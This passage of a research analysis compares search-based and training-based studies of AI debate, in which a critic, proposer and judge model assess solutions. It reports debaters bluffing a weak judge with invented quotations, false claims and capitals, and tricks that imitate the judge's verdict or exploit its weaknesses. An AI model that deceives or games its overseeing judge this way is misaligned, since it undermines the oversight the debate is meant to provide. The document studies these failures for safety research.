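Adding a critic helped the judge in both the search trees and the Google DeepMind runs, although the first judge answered in one word and the second reasoned at length. This agreement is good evidence that search can preview the effects of training, because the tasks and models were different too.

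Findings conflict on whether the critic has to improve along with the proposer. In Arcadia Alignment's trees, a fixed critic did as well as one that searched for its harshest critique. In preliminary training experiments, Kenton and colleagues found that frozen critics did about as well as having no critic, or worse, and they infer that training the proposer and critic together is essential.

That training result is reported in only one sentence, with no accuracy figures and no description of the frozen critic's instructions. The two results may also come from critics that behave differently. Arcadia Alignment's prompt forbids the critic to concede, so its fixed critic attacks from the start. The critic in the Google DeepMind runs often conceded early on and learned not to, and a frozen critic with the same tendency would keep conceding throughout. If this explains the difference, the two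 results are compatible, and a good prompt could achieve much of what training the critic did.

Some evidence fits this. Kenton and colleagues checked whether the proposer and critic were still learning by matching each saved version against opponents from slightly earlier and later in training. The critic showed no clear improvement after about a quarter of the run, and the proposer showed none after about 40%, yet accuracy didn't collapse afterwards. A critic that learns quickly to attack and then changes little is close to a fixed critic. But the test only compares versions 5% of the run apart, so it could miss slow progress.

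The other likely reason, which Arcadia Alignment anticipated, is that a proposer learns during training to get wrong solutions past an ordinary critic. Search tests this only weakly, because it picks among solutions that the starting model wrote with no knowledge of the critic. Training a proposer against a frozen copy of the starting model, with a prompt that forbids it to concede, would help separate the two explanations.

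Another Google DeepMind experiment may help explain why searching for harsher critiques gained so little. The researchers froze the proposer and trained only the critic, this time using the true answers. The critic learned to classify solutions reasonably well when rewarded for doing so correctly, but it improved only slowly when rewarded for bringing the judge to the true verdict. So it could often tell which solutions were wrong but had trouble getting the judge to agree. The researchers suspect that the judge's votes were too noisy to learn from or that the judge was too hard to persuade.

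If so, a pool of critiques may contain sound objections that don't persuade the judge, and search will not select them. The judge in the search trees could make the opposite mistake, since one wrong number from the critic was enough to lower its score for a program to zero. Either fault weakens the correlation between how harsh a critique is and whether it is true.

The evidence on rebuttals is more consistent. Kenton and colleagues weakened their judge by turning off its hidden reasoning and limiting its reply to fewer than fifty words, which made it more like the one-word judge in the search trees. The critic then bluffed by inventing quotations from the solution, falsely claiming that the proposer had misread the problem, and putting its claims in bold and capitals. Letting the proposer reply made the weakened judge's verdicts more reliable and raised its accuracy almost to that of the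 standard judge with a critic alone. In preliminary tests, the standard judge gained nothing from a reply.

The proposer's replies were not a good example of honest argument, as they also used capitals and accused the critic. They may have helped because the judge had the solution and could check whether a quotation was invented. Rebuttals lowered accuracy on the Lean proofs, where the judge could not look up a disputed lemma in a library. A reply is probably most useful when it points the judge to something it can check.

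### Habits that search cannot build

Search starts afresh on each question, whereas training changes how the debater argues on every question. Arcadia Alignment names this effect of training as a limit of its method, and worries that training could favour tricks that work on a judge whatever the question.

A calculation with invented numbers shows how large the difference can be. Suppose each solution has a 1 in 1,000 chance of including a sentence that imitates the judge's verdict, and suppose the judge is always fooled by it. A pool of 50 solutions would contain such a sentence on about 5% of questions, or one or two of Arcadia Alignment's 28, so the average result would hardly change.

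Suppose the same model trains on 512 debates per step, as the Qwen model did on MATH. At first the trick appears about once every two steps, and each time the reward makes it a little more likely on all questions. If its odds rise by 10% per step on average, more than half of all solutions contain it after 73 steps. Best-of-16 can't raise the share of solutions with the trick above 1.6% on any question.

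Kenton and colleagues have evidence that such tricks carry over easily to new problems. They repeated their runs with a fifth of the training problems. When the model was rewarded for true answers, it did much better on the training problems than on new ones. When it was rewarded by the judge's votes, the gap was much smaller. They infer that learning to convince a judge, honestly or not, generalises more easily than learning mathematics. A judge's weaknesses may be the same on every problem, whereas mathematical skills are more specific. They warn that a model could learn to hack everywhere from a small number of problems where hacking is rewarded.

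Search can still show signs of a weakness in the judge before training exploits it. If a judge favours long critiques, best-of-N will tend to pick the longest in the pool, and a researcher can see the lengths rise. But best-of-N can't pick a critique longer than any in the pool, while the critics trained without a word limit kept lengthening theirs until they won nearly every debate.

Training can also teach a model useful habits that it applies to every question. The NYU debaters learned to quote more from every story, and a critic could in principle learn to try the smallest possible input on every program. Per-question search would almost never try that input if the starting model rarely did.

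### What search says about exploration

Search shows what the starting model can already write, at least occasionally, and how the judge responds to it. If the refutation is in the pool and the judge rewards it, training can reinforce it. If the pool contains a trick that works better than the refutation, training will probably lead the model to use the trick too. Arcadia Alignment's trees gave early evidence of this failure on the programming problems, and it later appeared in Google DeepMind's training runs.

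A negative result is harder to interpret. In the programming problem about the production line, none of the 50 critiques of the wrong program contained a working counterexample. Reinforcement learning can't reward a counterexample that never appears, so more training on that problem alone might not help. But training on other problems could teach the critic to test small inputs, which might raise its chance of writing the counterexample in a single draft from 0.1% to 5%. The chance that at least one of sixteen drafts contains it would then rise from 1.6% to 56%.

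It seems too strong to say that a method must succeed under search to succeed in training. Searching for better critiques gave no measurable gain, yet training the critic seems to have mattered, if the preliminary result with frozen critics holds up. Gains from search don't guarantee gains from training either, since training can drift from a good argument to an easier trick that rarely appears in the starting model's samples.

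None of the training runs shows that debaters learned to find refutations the starting model couldn't have found. The critics' most convincing points were about skipped steps and, with the weakened judge, copying mistakes, and a starting model could plausibly have noticed either. Anthropic found that search still improved trained debaters, which shows that some of their samples contain better arguments than others, but not where those better arguments came from.

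A researcher could test this directly by collecting the refutations that a trained critic writes on new problems and computing how likely the starting model was to write each one. Search could have found those with a chance of one in a hundred, but not those with a chance of one in a million. Searching over the critic's drafts at several points in its training would show whether refutations become more common or only more forceful. Arcadia Alignment says it intends to compare its search results with full training runs.
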